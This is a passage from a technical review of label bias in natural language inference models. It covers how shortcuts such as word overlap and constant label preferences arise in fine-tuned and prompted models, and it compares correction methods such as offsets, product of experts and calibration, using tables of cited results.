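The split between the last two causes is only an estimate. If the analyst used only the lowest-overlap group's rates as the baseline, the shortcut would account for 341 answers and the constant preference for 219.

### Where the procedure fails

When causes interact, the effect attributed to each one depends on the order in which the analyst removes them. The overlap shortcut can't affect an item whose hypothesis never reaches the model. If a quarter of the full-overlap items were among the truncated ones, removing the shortcut first would have eliminated only about 200 entailment answers instead of 270. Fixing the truncation would then have eliminated about 370 instead of 300. The total is the same, and neither split is more correct.

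A model trained with faulty code is harder to diagnose, because the fault can end up in its weights. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* gives the example of an image classifier trained on some images that were flipped by mistake. The network may learn to recognise the flipped images and reverse its predictions for them, so it still works fairly well and nobody notices the error.

The NLI equivalent would be a model trained with premise and hypothesis exchanged. It would reproduce its published accuracy as long as the evaluation code made the same mistake. With correct evaluation code, it would seem biased against entailment, and the analyst might wrongly blame that code. Reading the training inputs as well as the test inputs could reveal the mistake. Exchanging the texts at test time too would make this model usable, but a model whose training code cut off many of the hypotheses would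 need retraining on complete texts.

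## What corrects the bias in a fine-tuned classifier, and at what cost?

Subtracting a fixed amount from the favoured label's score removes a constant preference without retraining. The word-overlap shortcut is much harder to correct. Researchers have tried changing the training data and the training method, but most of these changes raise accuracy on HANS− and lower it on HANS+ or MNLI.

### Subtracting an offset from each score

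The simplest correction subtracts an offset b_k from the score s_k of each label k and picks the label with the highest s_k − b_k. Only the differences between offsets matter, so a three-label model has two numbers to set. An analyst can choose them using a labelled sample of the data the model will run on, for example so that the model predicts each label as often as it occurs in the sample.

In the example from the first section, a constant push of 1.5 raised a pair's entailment score from 1 to 2.5, above its neutral score of 2. Subtracting 1.5 from every entailment score makes the pair neutral again. If the push is the same for every pair, this offset does no harm, because it restores the original scores. If the surplus of entailment answers has another cause, the offset also makes some correct answers wrong. For example, a truly entailed pair that scores 3 for entailment and 2 for neutral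 would become neutral.

### Correcting for different class proportions

Sometimes the right offsets follow from the class proportions. A model that has learned its training data well gives each label a probability proportional to π_train(k), the label's share of the training data, times the probability of seeing such a pair under that label. If only the label shares change, dividing by the old share and multiplying by the new one gives the corrected probability:

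p′(k|x) ∝ p(k|x) · π_new(k) / π_train(k)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The correction is the same as adding the logarithm of π_new(k)/π_train(k) to each label's score.

SICK's training data are 56.4% neutral, 28.9% entailment and 14.8% contradiction. Suppose a model trained on it has to label a balanced dataset.

| | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction |
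|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for one pair | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| π_new / π_train | 0.59 | 1.15 | 2.25 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Corrected probability | 27% | 32% | 41% |

The least likely label has become the most likely. The formula relies on the model's probabilities being accurate. An overconfident model might have given neutral a probability of 95% for this pair, and the correction would not have changed the predicted label.

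The new label proportions are often unknown. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates them from unlabelled data, using the rates in the confusion matrix and the predicted share of each label. This reverses the calculation in the section on per-class accuracy, which found the predicted shares from the label proportions and the rates.

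Suppose that on a new dataset the invented model from that section predicts 44% entailment, 38.8% neutral and 17.2% contradiction. With q for the unknown true shares and the model's rates as coefficients, the three equations are:

0.95 q_E + 0.35 q_N + 0.20 q_C = 0.440

0.04 q_E + 0.60 q_N + 0.10 q_C = 0.388

0.01 q_E + 0.05 q_N + 0.70 q_C = 0.172

The solution is 20% entailment, 60% neutral and 20% contradiction. The model's raw output made entailment look like the most common label, but it is a third as common as neutral. These shares can serve as π_new in the formula above. Lipton and colleagues instead weight the training examples by the ratio of new to old shares, then retrain the model.

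The equations have no unique solution if the model treats two classes alike, as a collapsed model does with all of them. In less extreme cases, Lipton and colleagues suggest using the model's probabilities instead of its predicted labels, or merging the classes it can't separate. They also warn that correcting for a shift that never happened can damage the classifier, so they recommend first testing whether the share of predictions in each class has changed. Their experiments used images rather than text.

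The method assumes that each class keeps the same kind of items across datasets, and HANS badly violates this assumption. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT correctly labeled 84% of the entailment pairs in MNLI's validation data. Since BERT labels pairs from the other classes "entailment" far less often, no mix of MNLI-like pairs could make it give that answer more than 84% of the time. The BERT model in the original HANS study answered "entailment" on about 93% of HANS. The equations would therefore put entailment's share above 100% and at least one other class's share below zero. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, which here would leave a mix almost entirely of entailment and strengthen the preference that the correction was supposed to remove.

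### Why one offset can't repair the overlap shortcut

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured BERT's accuracy on HANS at different thresholds for answering "entailment". BERT could separate the entailment examples from the non-entailment ones, but only with a very high threshold. This fits the earlier estimate that a neutral threshold would raise BERT's HANS accuracy by about 15 points.

A threshold that corrects the bias on some examples can worsen it on others. On SNLI, Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT leans towards entailment at full word overlap and away from it at low overlap. The table estimates what a single offset would do to both groups. The figures are approximate because they assume that the scores in each group follow equally wide bell curves and use the same scale.

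| Offset | Full overlap, entailment | Full overlap, non-entailment | Overlap under 0.2, entailment | Overlap under 0.2, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 13.3% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| Neutral at full overlap | 79% | 79% | 4% | 100% |
| Neutral at low overlap | 100% | 2% | 84% | 84% |

The low-overlap group excludes pairs with no shared words. Removing the model's label bias on one group reduces one label's accuracy in the other to nearly zero. A separate offset for each band of overlap would avoid this, but it needs labelled pairs for every band, and full-overlap pairs that aren't entailed are rare in ordinary data. Separate offsets also wouldn't improve the model's ability to tell the labels apart.

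### Adding and removing training pairs

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. After training on the enlarged dataset, BERT, ESIM and SPINN all nearly solved HANS. The effect on MNLI accuracy varied.

| Model | MNLI accuracy, ordinary training | MNLI accuracy, with HANS-like pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| ESIM | 77.3% | 77.6% |
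| SPINN | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| DA | 72.4% | 66.0% |

DA, which lost 6.4 points, was also the model that still failed on parts of HANS. It ignores word order, so the new pairs could probably only make it rely less on word overlap, which is a useful clue on MNLI.

The main risk of adding training data is that BERT learns a new shortcut. When the added data contained only non-entailed passives, its accuracy on entailed passives fell to 0%. Added pairs should therefore include both entailed and non-entailed examples of every construction.

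Some of what BERT learned did transfer, since it handled sentences beginning with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably" even when the added data left them out. McCoy and colleagues also tried an outside test set of comparisons, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", where swapping the two animals changes the meaning. The HANS-like pairs helped greatly on the short sentences and modestly on the long ones.

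Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, created extra training data without templates by shuffling single words, or chunks of two or three words, in training pairs. They trained BERT to give the shuffled pairs a fourth label, "invalid". On HANS, accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1% on non-entailed subsequence items and from 2.7% to 11.5% on non-entailed constituent items. Accuracy on entailed subsequence and constituent items stayed above 99%, but it dropped on entailed lexical overlap items. The model also wrongly labelled about 1.3% of ordinary MNLI pairs invalid.

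Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, targeted clues in the hypothesis, which alone let ELECTRA-Small reach 61.6% on SNLI. A language model edited premises so that the same hypothesis needed a different label, and its wording alone no longer predicted the label.

Deleting training pairs can reverse a bias instead of removing it, and can sharply lower accuracy. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, removed every MNLI pair that a bag-of-words model got right and trained BERT on the rest. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 54.9%. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, the published F1 scores imply that BERT got only about 3% of the entailed items right and 98% of the others, so it now favored non-entailment. This is probably because overlap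 points to the wrong label in most of the remaining pairs, so BERT could fit them by learning the opposite rule. ESIM and DA, trained the same way, scored 27% on MNLI, well below chance.

### Product of experts

Product of experts keeps all the pairs but reduces what the model can learn from the easy ones. It uses a weak model, which is meant to pick up only the shortcuts, alongside the main model. During training, the program combines their probabilities p_w and p_m and computes the loss on the result:

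y = softmax(log p_w + log p_m)

This multiplies the weak and main models' probabilities for each label and rescales the products to add up to 1. The final system uses only the main model.

Suppose a pair has high overlap. The weak model gives entailment 90% and the other labels 5% each, while the main model gives entailment 40% and the others 30% each. The products are 0.36, 0.015 and 0.015, which normalize to 92% for entailment and 4% for each of the other labels. The training signal on the main model's score for the right label is one minus that label's combined probability. If entailment is right, the signal is 0.08, compared with 0.60 without the weak model. If contradiction is right, the signal is 0.96, compared with 0.70. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong label.

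He and colleagues developed an equivalent method and compared several weak models. The HANS accuracies in this table are calculated from their F1 scores, with entailed items first and non-entailed items second in each cell.

| BERT's training | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 99% / 4% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6% |
| Weak model sees only the hypothesis | 84.3% | 96% / 69% | 98% / 14% | 100% / 26% |
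| Weak model uses overlap, negation and length | 81.7% | 87% / 62% | 96% / 27% | 94% / 47% |

Correcting with the weak model built around word overlap worked best on two of the three heuristics, as expected, but lowered the MNLI score by nearly three points. Surprisingly, correcting with the hypothesis-only model worked best on lexical overlap, even though a model that doesn't see the premise can't measure overlap. Chance may have played a part, although none of the 100 ordinary BERT models in the earlier seed study reached 69% on these items. Training time may also have contributed, since the two corrected models trained for eight passes through the data and the ordinary one for only four.

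### Forgettable examples and longer training

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues look for hard pairs without specifying a shortcut in advance. They train a small model for five passes and record which pairs it gets right after each pass. A pair is "forgettable" if the model never gets it right, or gets it right and later wrong. With a bag-of-words model, 63,390 of MNLI's 392,703 training pairs were forgettable. They then train BERT on all of MNLI for three passes, followed by three more on the forgettable pairs alone at a lower learning rate.

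The forgettable pairs reverse the usual link between word overlap and entailment. In MNLI as a whole, the average overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words in the two texts) is 0.33 for entailment and 0.22 for the other labels. Among the forgettable pairs, it is 0.26 for entailment and 0.30 for the others. Extra training on the same number of random pairs raised HANS accuracy by less than a point, compared with almost eight points for the forgettable pairs, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. The first round of training on the full data is also necessary, since BERT trained only on the forgettable pairs scored 68% on MNLI.

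Rajaee and colleagues compared this method with product of experts, which used a small version of BERT as the weak model, and with simply training for 20 passes instead of three. The accuracies are averages over three seeds, and d′ and c are calculated from those averages.

| Model and method | MNLI | HANS+ | HANS− | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.2% | 98.5% | 29.3% | 1.6 | −1.4 |
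| BERT, longer training | 83.4% | 99.0% | 32.6% | 1.9 | −1.4 |
| BERT, forgettable examples | 82.7% | 91.8% | 55.9% | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| BERT, product of experts | 80.0% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.2% | 98.5% | 48.2% | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 86.9% | 97.8% | 48.2% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| RoBERTa, forgettable examples | 85.6% | 88.1% | 69.7% | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 84.6% | 79.3% | 71.4% | 1.4 | −0.1 |

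Longer training barely helped. BERT gained three points on HANS−, less than the spread between seeds, and RoBERTa gained nothing. Min and colleagues, however, report that training BERT for more than 10 passes significantly improved HANS performance in all their settings, though they give no figures.

Judging by the last two columns, training on forgettable examples seems to work mostly by moving the threshold. BERT's criterion moved more than halfway to neutral, while its sensitivity stayed about the same. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues observed this directly when they found that the best threshold for HANS after training on forgettable pairs was the ordinary 0.5.

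Results on MNLI also suggest a general bias against answering "entailment". In the original study, overall accuracy on MNLI fell by only about one point, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 84.0% to 80.2%, while accuracy on the other pairs rose slightly, from 84.9% to 85.6%.

Most of the method's gain on HANS− must come from something other than the forgettable pairs that resemble HANS−. When Rajaee and colleagues removed all 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap, BERT still scored 50.3% on HANS−, compared with 55.9% when they were included and 29.3% without the method. This would make sense if the second round of training mainly shifts the threshold.

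Product of experts nearly removed the preference on HANS, but BERT's sensitivity fell by almost half. Its score dropped 27 points on HANS+ and more than four on MNLI. HANS may understate how well the method works, though. On WANLI, whose pairs come from a language model and human reviewers, the same BERT model improved from 56.9% to 71.6%, while the forgettable-examples method produced a gain of only two points.

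### Results from 2026

The downside of product of experts depends heavily on the weak model. Ravuru and Srivastava used a much simpler one, whose only input is whether a pair has certain features, such as high overlap or a negation in the hypothesis. These are the results for BERT on HANS−.

| HANS− items | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5% | 54.3% |
| Subsequence | 1.4% | 15.3% |
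| Constituent | 5.3% | 29.0% |

Accuracy on HANS+ stayed above 97%, and MNLI accuracy fell by about one point. That is a much better trade-off than the 27-point loss on HANS+ described above, but the model still gets most of HANS− wrong. The results also varied a lot between seeds.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried retraining only the classification layer, on MNLI pairs balanced for the same features. This should have worked if the layer's badly placed boundary were the only problem, but BERT lost 3.4 points on MNLI with no compensating improvement on HANS. Delbari and Pilehvar's probe did far better with a frozen encoder, but it was trained on HANS labels. MNLI pairs may not contain enough information to place the boundary correctly, even after balancing. The balancing was also rather coarse, since its overlap features included any pair with more than 40% or 50% overlap, while HANS tests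 only full overlap.

A third method erases the directions in BERT's vectors that encode the suspected features. It lowered the MNLI score by about 15 points, presumably because the model also uses those directions for legitimate inferences.

### The bias at low overlap remains

All three methods that Rajaee and colleagues compared improved accuracy on non-entailment for SNLI pairs with full overlap, and product of experts improved it most. On pairs with little or no overlap, they did about as well as ordinary training, so the models still favored non-entailment and missed many entailments. Training on forgettable examples may make this slightly worse. In Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' results on MNLI, BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs with below-average overlap fell from 76.0% to 73.4%.

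The same weakness appears on the Stress Test pairs with "and true is true" added, for which He et al. report F1 scores by label. Ordinary BERT scored 83 on contradiction, 59 on neutral and 19 on entailment, apparently because it labelled most of the entailed pairs neutral. Product of experts with the overlap-based weak model lowered the entailment score to 15, and with the hypothesis-only weak model raised it to only 27.5.

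Fully correcting the bias would require making the model less likely to answer "entailment" at full overlap and more likely to at low overlap. Balancing the labels within each band of overlap, as Delbari and Pilehvar did, aims to do both, but HANS can't show whether it works at low overlap.

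## Do prompted large language models favour a label too?

Prompted models often favour a label, but which one is hard to predict. Studies from 2026 describe models that overuse entailment, models that seem to lean towards neutral, and one that almost never chose neutral. This is partly because a prompted model has no classification layer trained for the task. It answers with a word, letter or digit that the prompt defines, and it may produce one of these more often for reasons unrelated to inference.

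### What the preference can attach to

Suppose a prompt defines 0 as entailment, 1 as neutral and 2 as contradiction, and the model answers "1" far too often. It may favour neutral as a judgement, as a fine-tuned classifier can, or it may favour the digit 1 or the middle option in the list. Changing the definitions distinguishes between these explanations. The table shows which digit the model would overuse under each.

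| Definitions, in the order listed | Prefers the digit 1 | Prefers the meaning "neutral" | Prefers the middle option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 entailment, 1 neutral, 2 contradiction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 neutral, 1 entailment, 2 contradiction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 neutral, 0 entailment, 2 contradiction | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A model may have several of these preferences at once. The digits can be assigned to the meanings in six ways and listed in six orders, which makes 36 prompts. Across all 36, each digit has every meaning and every position equally often. If "1" still makes up more than a third of the answers on balanced data, the model prefers the digit itself. The same reasoning works for meanings and positions. The answers in any worked examples need to change to match each prompt's definitions.

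When a model answers in words, it may also favour a label because of how common the word is or how many tokens it has. Replacing the words with digits removes both causes, although the model may prefer some digits to others.

Prompted models can also favour a label for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Reif and Schwartz separately tested 18 tasks with interchangeable labels, such as the letters in a multiple-choice question, where a preference for "A" can't come from what "A" means. The models were usually less biased on these tasks than on the full set of 279, but their accuracy still differed widely between classes. Instruction-tuned models given eight or more examples were often more biased on the 18 tasks than on the full set.

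### The lean towards "1"

Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families. They used two sizes from each family, with a base and an instruction-tuned version of each size. The NLI test had 6,000 pairs from SNLI and 6,000 from MNLI, with equal numbers of each label. The main prompt contained an instruction and two worked examples, and they took the digit with the highest probability as the model's answer.

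The models generally leaned strongly towards "1". Gemma3-27B had the strongest lean, and Llama3.1-8B never answered "2".

The paper defines "1" inconsistently. Its method section lists 0, 1 and 2 as neutral, entailment and contradiction, so the lean towards "1" would be the familiar preference for entailment. The prompt printed in the appendix defines 0 as entailment, 1 as neutral and 2 as contradiction. If the models received that prompt, they leaned towards neutral. Both versions define "2" as contradiction, so Llama3.1-8B never used the contradiction label.

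Bhatt and Ivanova don't report any runs with different definitions or a different order, so their results can't show whether the models favoured a meaning, the digit 1 or the middle option. The models probably weren't copying from the worked examples, because the answers in those examples are 0 and 2.

All 12 models leaned moderately towards "No" on yes–no questions. The example answered "Yes" comes last in the printed prompts, so the models weren't simply repeating the most recent answer. The lean could be extreme for a single model and dataset. The base version of Llama3.1-8B had a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.41 on bAbI, a set of simple reading comprehension questions. With two balanced labels, that means it gave the same answer, presumably "No", to 91% of the questions.

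Larger and instruction-tuned versions usually spread their answers more evenly. On MNLI, the TVD was 0.33 for the base Llama3.1-8B and 0.22 for the instruction-tuned version.

### How examples in the prompt tilt the answers

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the prompt's examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its pretraining data. Given three positive film reviews followed by a negative one as examples, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of a balanced test set negative. With another prompt, reversing the order of two examples cut its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. When sorting texts into 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

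Somewhat later models were less affected by an uneven mix of labels in the examples. Reif and Schwartz gave Llama-2 and Mistral models eight examples for two-label tasks and varied the mix. Bias barely rose until at least seven of the eight examples had the same label.

The choice of examples still mattered a great deal. Reif and Schwartz gave the base version of Llama-2 7B five different sets of examples for each task. With the best set for each task, its F1 score averaged 0.57 and its relative standard deviation (RSD) 0.38. With the worst set, the averages were 0.36 and 1.08. A two-label model that always gives the same answer has an RSD of 1 on balanced data, so with the worst sets the model came close to doing this on many tasks. A preference measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves with another.

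### Correcting with a placeholder

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt. It replaces the test input with a placeholder such as "N/A" and records the probability of each label. An unbiased model should give every label the same probability. In one sentiment prompt with one positive and one negative example, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability for a real input x by its probability for the placeholder:

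corrected score of label k = p(k | x) / p(k | placeholder)

In this invented example, the model's answer changes from entailment to neutral.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the placeholder | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability for a real pair | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Corrected score | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

Contextual calibration uses the same arithmetic as the previous section's correction for class proportions, but with the placeholder's probabilities in place of the training shares. On CB, a three-label entailment dataset, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 45.2% to 60.7% with four examples in the prompt. On RTE it made little difference. Accuracy rose 1.7 points with four examples and fell 0.7 points with eight.

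This method is awkward for NLI because "N/A" in both text slots can itself push a model towards entailment (see the section on diagnostic tests). *Batch Calibration* attributes some large failures to this, but the explanation may be incomplete. If the placeholder makes entailment look too likely, the formula should penalise entailment too much, yet the paper describes the corrected predictions on QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) as biased towards entailment.

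The paper's alternative is to average the model's scores over a batch of real, unlabelled items and subtract that average from each item's scores. The table gives accuracies for two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model with one example per label in the prompt.

| Dataset | Model | No correction | Placeholder | Batch average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | PaLM 2-S | 68.5% | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| MNLI | PaLM 2-L | 72.8% | 79.5% | 81.3% |
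| RTE | PaLM 2-S | 80.9% | 79.8% | 83.5% |
| RTE | PaLM 2-L | 75.1% | 80.0% | 85.4% |
| CB | PaLM 2-S | 45.7% | 29.6% | 78.2% |
| CB | PaLM 2-L | 92.9% | 85.7% | 93.2% |
| QNLI | PaLM 2-S | 81.2% | 56.9% | 82.5% |
| QNLI | PaLM 2-L | 64.7% | 69.7% | 87.9% |

The batch average beat the placeholder in all eight rows and never lowered accuracy, but it treats any lean in the average as bias. If most of the batch is neutral, a high average for neutral is correct, and subtracting it pushes the model towards wrong answers. According to the paper, about ten items are enough for good results, but a random batch that small can easily be lopsided.

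### Correcting with labelled examples

Bhatt and Ivanova avoid this problem with a calibration set that has equal numbers of each label. Their method, RBCorr, averages the log-probability of each answer option over the set and subtracts that average from the option's log-probability on every test item. This is the fixed offset from the previous section, applied to digits or words instead of a classifier's outputs. A set of 100 questions was usually enough. They compared RBCorr with the other two corrections on Llama3.1-8B. Each table cell gives the accuracy and then the TVD.

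| Dataset and version | No correction | Placeholder | Batch average | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, base | 49.0%, 0.333 | 60.7%, 0.304 | 53.3%, 0.190 | 54.4%, 0.111 |
| SNLI, instruction-tuned | 53.4%, 0.305 | 54.6%, 0.210 | 55.6%, 0.223 | 57.1%, 0.101 |
| MNLI, base | 49.2%, 0.331 | 57.9%, 0.332 | 58.0%, 0.191 | 59.1%, 0.117 |
| MNLI, instruction-tuned | 59.7%, 0.221 | 64.1%, 0.204 | 63.3%, 0.145 | 64.4%, 0.117 |

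RBCorr reduced the skew most in every row and gave the best accuracy in all but one. The exception was the base model on SNLI, where the placeholder correction raised accuracy by almost 12 points but left nearly all of the skew. It may have moved the surplus predictions from one label to another where they happened to cause fewer errors. Judged by accuracy alone, it would have looked like the most successful correction for label bias.

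The preference accounts for only part of the models' errors. After RBCorr, the base model's label totals on SNLI were 11 points away from balanced, but 46% of its answers were still wrong because it mostly couldn't tell the labels apart. On bAbI, the same correction removed almost all of the imbalance and raised accuracy from 59.0% to 87.9%, so the preference had been hiding an ability to answer the questions.

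Offsets rarely worked outside the setting in which Bhatt and Ivanova had estimated them. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the original reduction in bias and gain in accuracy. Only 10% of transfers succeeded between models in the same family, 10% between prompt formats, and 22% between datasets of the same question type. The standard is strict, but these results suggest that the preference depends on the combination of model, prompt and data. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

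The prompt's own examples can replace a separate labelled calibration set. Reif and Schwartz remove one example from the prompt, have the model label it using the others, and repeat this for every example. They average the resulting probabilities as they do for BiasScore, then use the average to correct the model's predictions as Zhao and colleagues do. With 8 or 16 examples, this worked better on the Llama-2 models than using "N/A" or random words as a placeholder. The "N/A" correction brought little or no gain and made the instruction-tuned models more biased. Considerable RSD remained even with Reif and Schwartz's method.

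### Labels of different lengths

When the answer is a word or phrase, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token multiplies the result by a number below one, so long labels tend to get lower probabilities. A common remedy is to take the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for a label with n tokens. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows that this creates a bias towards long labels instead. Once a model has produced the first part of a long label, the remaining tokens are often almost certain, which raises the average.

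Their correction takes the geometric mean and then divides it by the value for a placeholder:

score of label k = [p(k | x)]^(1/n) / placeholder value of k

Suppose that "neutral" is one token with a probability of 0.40, and "contradiction" splits into two tokens with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.99.

| | "neutral" | "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.40 | 0.297 |
| Geometric mean | 0.40 | 0.545 |
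| Geometric mean for the placeholder | 0.35 | 0.497 |
| Corrected score | 1.14 | 1.10 |

With the geometric mean alone, "contradiction" scores highest because its second token is predictable. Dividing by the placeholder value puts "neutral" first again. The plain product already ranked the labels correctly in this case, since a nearly certain second token barely lowers the longer label's score. Length probably matters more for phrases such as "not enough information", where many continuations could follow the first word.

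With five examples in the prompt, the correction improved average F1 by 6.9 to 8.8 points over the next best method, depending on the model. None of the eight main datasets was for NLI, though, and the gains were largest where there were many long labels. On the two datasets with only four or five labels, the correction did worse than the uncorrected probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B on a four-label news dataset, F1 fell from 83.8 to 78.0. NLI has only two or three labels, so the correction may not help there either. Using single digits or letters as labels avoids the length problem.

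### Literal readings

A model can also overuse entailment because it misunderstands the premise. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 8 to 111 billion parameters on everyday conversation in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Many items depend on sarcasm, politeness or exaggeration. In one, a father says he has told Raj 100 times not to play ball in the house, and the hypothesis is that the father has told him so 99 times before. The gold label is contradiction, because the father was exaggerating.

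The pooled answers of four models leaned heavily towards entailment. When entailment was the right label, the models chose it 78.8% of the time. When contradiction was right, they chose entailment 53.8% of the time and contradiction only 23.1%. Always answering "contradiction" would have outscored all five models, since 57.5% of the items were contradictions.

Singh and colleagues attribute this to literal reading, and a multiple-choice version of the test supports their explanation. That version had no entailment label to favour, but 59.1% of the wrong answers were still the literal interpretation. If the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, the expected share would have been 33.3%.

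Literal reading may not fully explain why the models favour "entailment". Gemma-4-31B got 86% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 43% of the NLI items. The items differed and the formats aren't equally hard, but a model that usually rejects the literal option in one format shouldn't accept the literal reading so often in the other. The printed Hindi prompt also lists "Entailment" first among the permitted answers, so the models may have favoured the word or its position. They probably weren't repeating the most recent label, because the last worked example is neutral.

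The choice of items makes the causes hard to separate. Singh and colleagues deliberately included many contradictions that look like entailments when taken literally, much as HANS includes non-entailments with high word overlap. Adding entailments that look like contradictions when taken literally would help. In one item, an aunt greets a latecomer with "The VIP has arrived". If the hypothesis were that she is annoyed, a literal reader would answer "contradiction", while a model with a constant preference for entailment would correctly answer "entailment".

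Some gold labels are debatable too. In another item, an aunt tells a relative that she looks thin, and the hypothesis is that the aunt was mocking the relative's health. The gold label is contradiction because such remarks conventionally express concern. Four of the five models answered "neutral", which is reasonable for a reader who doesn't assume that convention.

### Remembered facts

Models can also answer "entail" because they have memorized the hypothesis as true, regardless of the premise. McKenna and colleagues tested this by asking each model whether each hypothesis was true, without showing it the premise. They then compared how often the model answered "entail" for the hypotheses it had marked true with how often it did so for the others.

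In ordinary pairs, true hypotheses might actually be entailed more often, so a difference there would prove little. McKenna and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison after replacing each premise with a random one, which usually removes the entailment (see the section on diagnostic tests). The models still answered "entail" more often when they had called the hypothesis true.

This is a shortcut, so the size of the surplus depends on the subject matter. The surplus should be small on HANS, where sentences such as "the doctor paid the actor" don't describe specific people or events that a model could have memorized, but it could be large on claims about famous people. In fact checking, the shortcut would lead a model to label a familiar claim as supported by a source that doesn't mention it. A fixed offset can't correct this, as with the overlap shortcut.

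### A model that almost never chose neutral

In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama models on 1,000 pairs from a dataset for detecting gender stereotypes, such as "The woman ate a bagel" and "The nurse ate a bagel". The correct label for every pair is neutral. The table gives the probability of each label, including results for Llama-3.1 with two prompts meant to reduce social bias.

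| Model and prompt | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3B), ordinary prompt | 22.7% | 0.3% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B), ordinary prompt | 17.4% | 81.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1, explains invalid assumptions first | 0.6% | 75.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1, prompt based on a causal model of bias | 38.4% | 61.1% | 0.5% |

Llama-3.2 chose neutral clearly less often than the third of the time expected from random guessing. This result may not extend to other data, because the pairs are the first 1,000 in a very large set built from templates, and many of them probably resemble each other. The model may also have treated "the woman" and "the nurse" as two different people and labelled the pair a contradiction. The test included no entailed or contradictory pairs, so it can't show whether the model would have used those labels correctly.

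The three Llama-3.1 rows are more informative about the effect of the prompt because the model's weights and the sentence pairs were the same in all of them. The most common wrong answer was entailment with two of the prompts and contradiction with the third.

### Newer and larger models

The preference generally shrinks as models grow, though not steadily. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested inferences that depend on words such as "possibly" and "probably". For example, something being possible doesn't imply that it is probable. Most models had a fixed preference for "Yes" or "No" that wasn't visible in their overall accuracy. The rank correlation between model size and the strength of the preference was −0.89 for the Qwen 3 family, −0.60 for Gemma 3 and −0.40 for Gemma 4. No family improved with every increase in size, and in Gemma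 3 the preference jumped at 1 billion parameters before falling again.

No per-class NLI results appear to have been published for the strongest models of late 2026, so it isn't known whether they favour a label. If they do, the gold labels may be part of the reason. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, supposedly got wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one.
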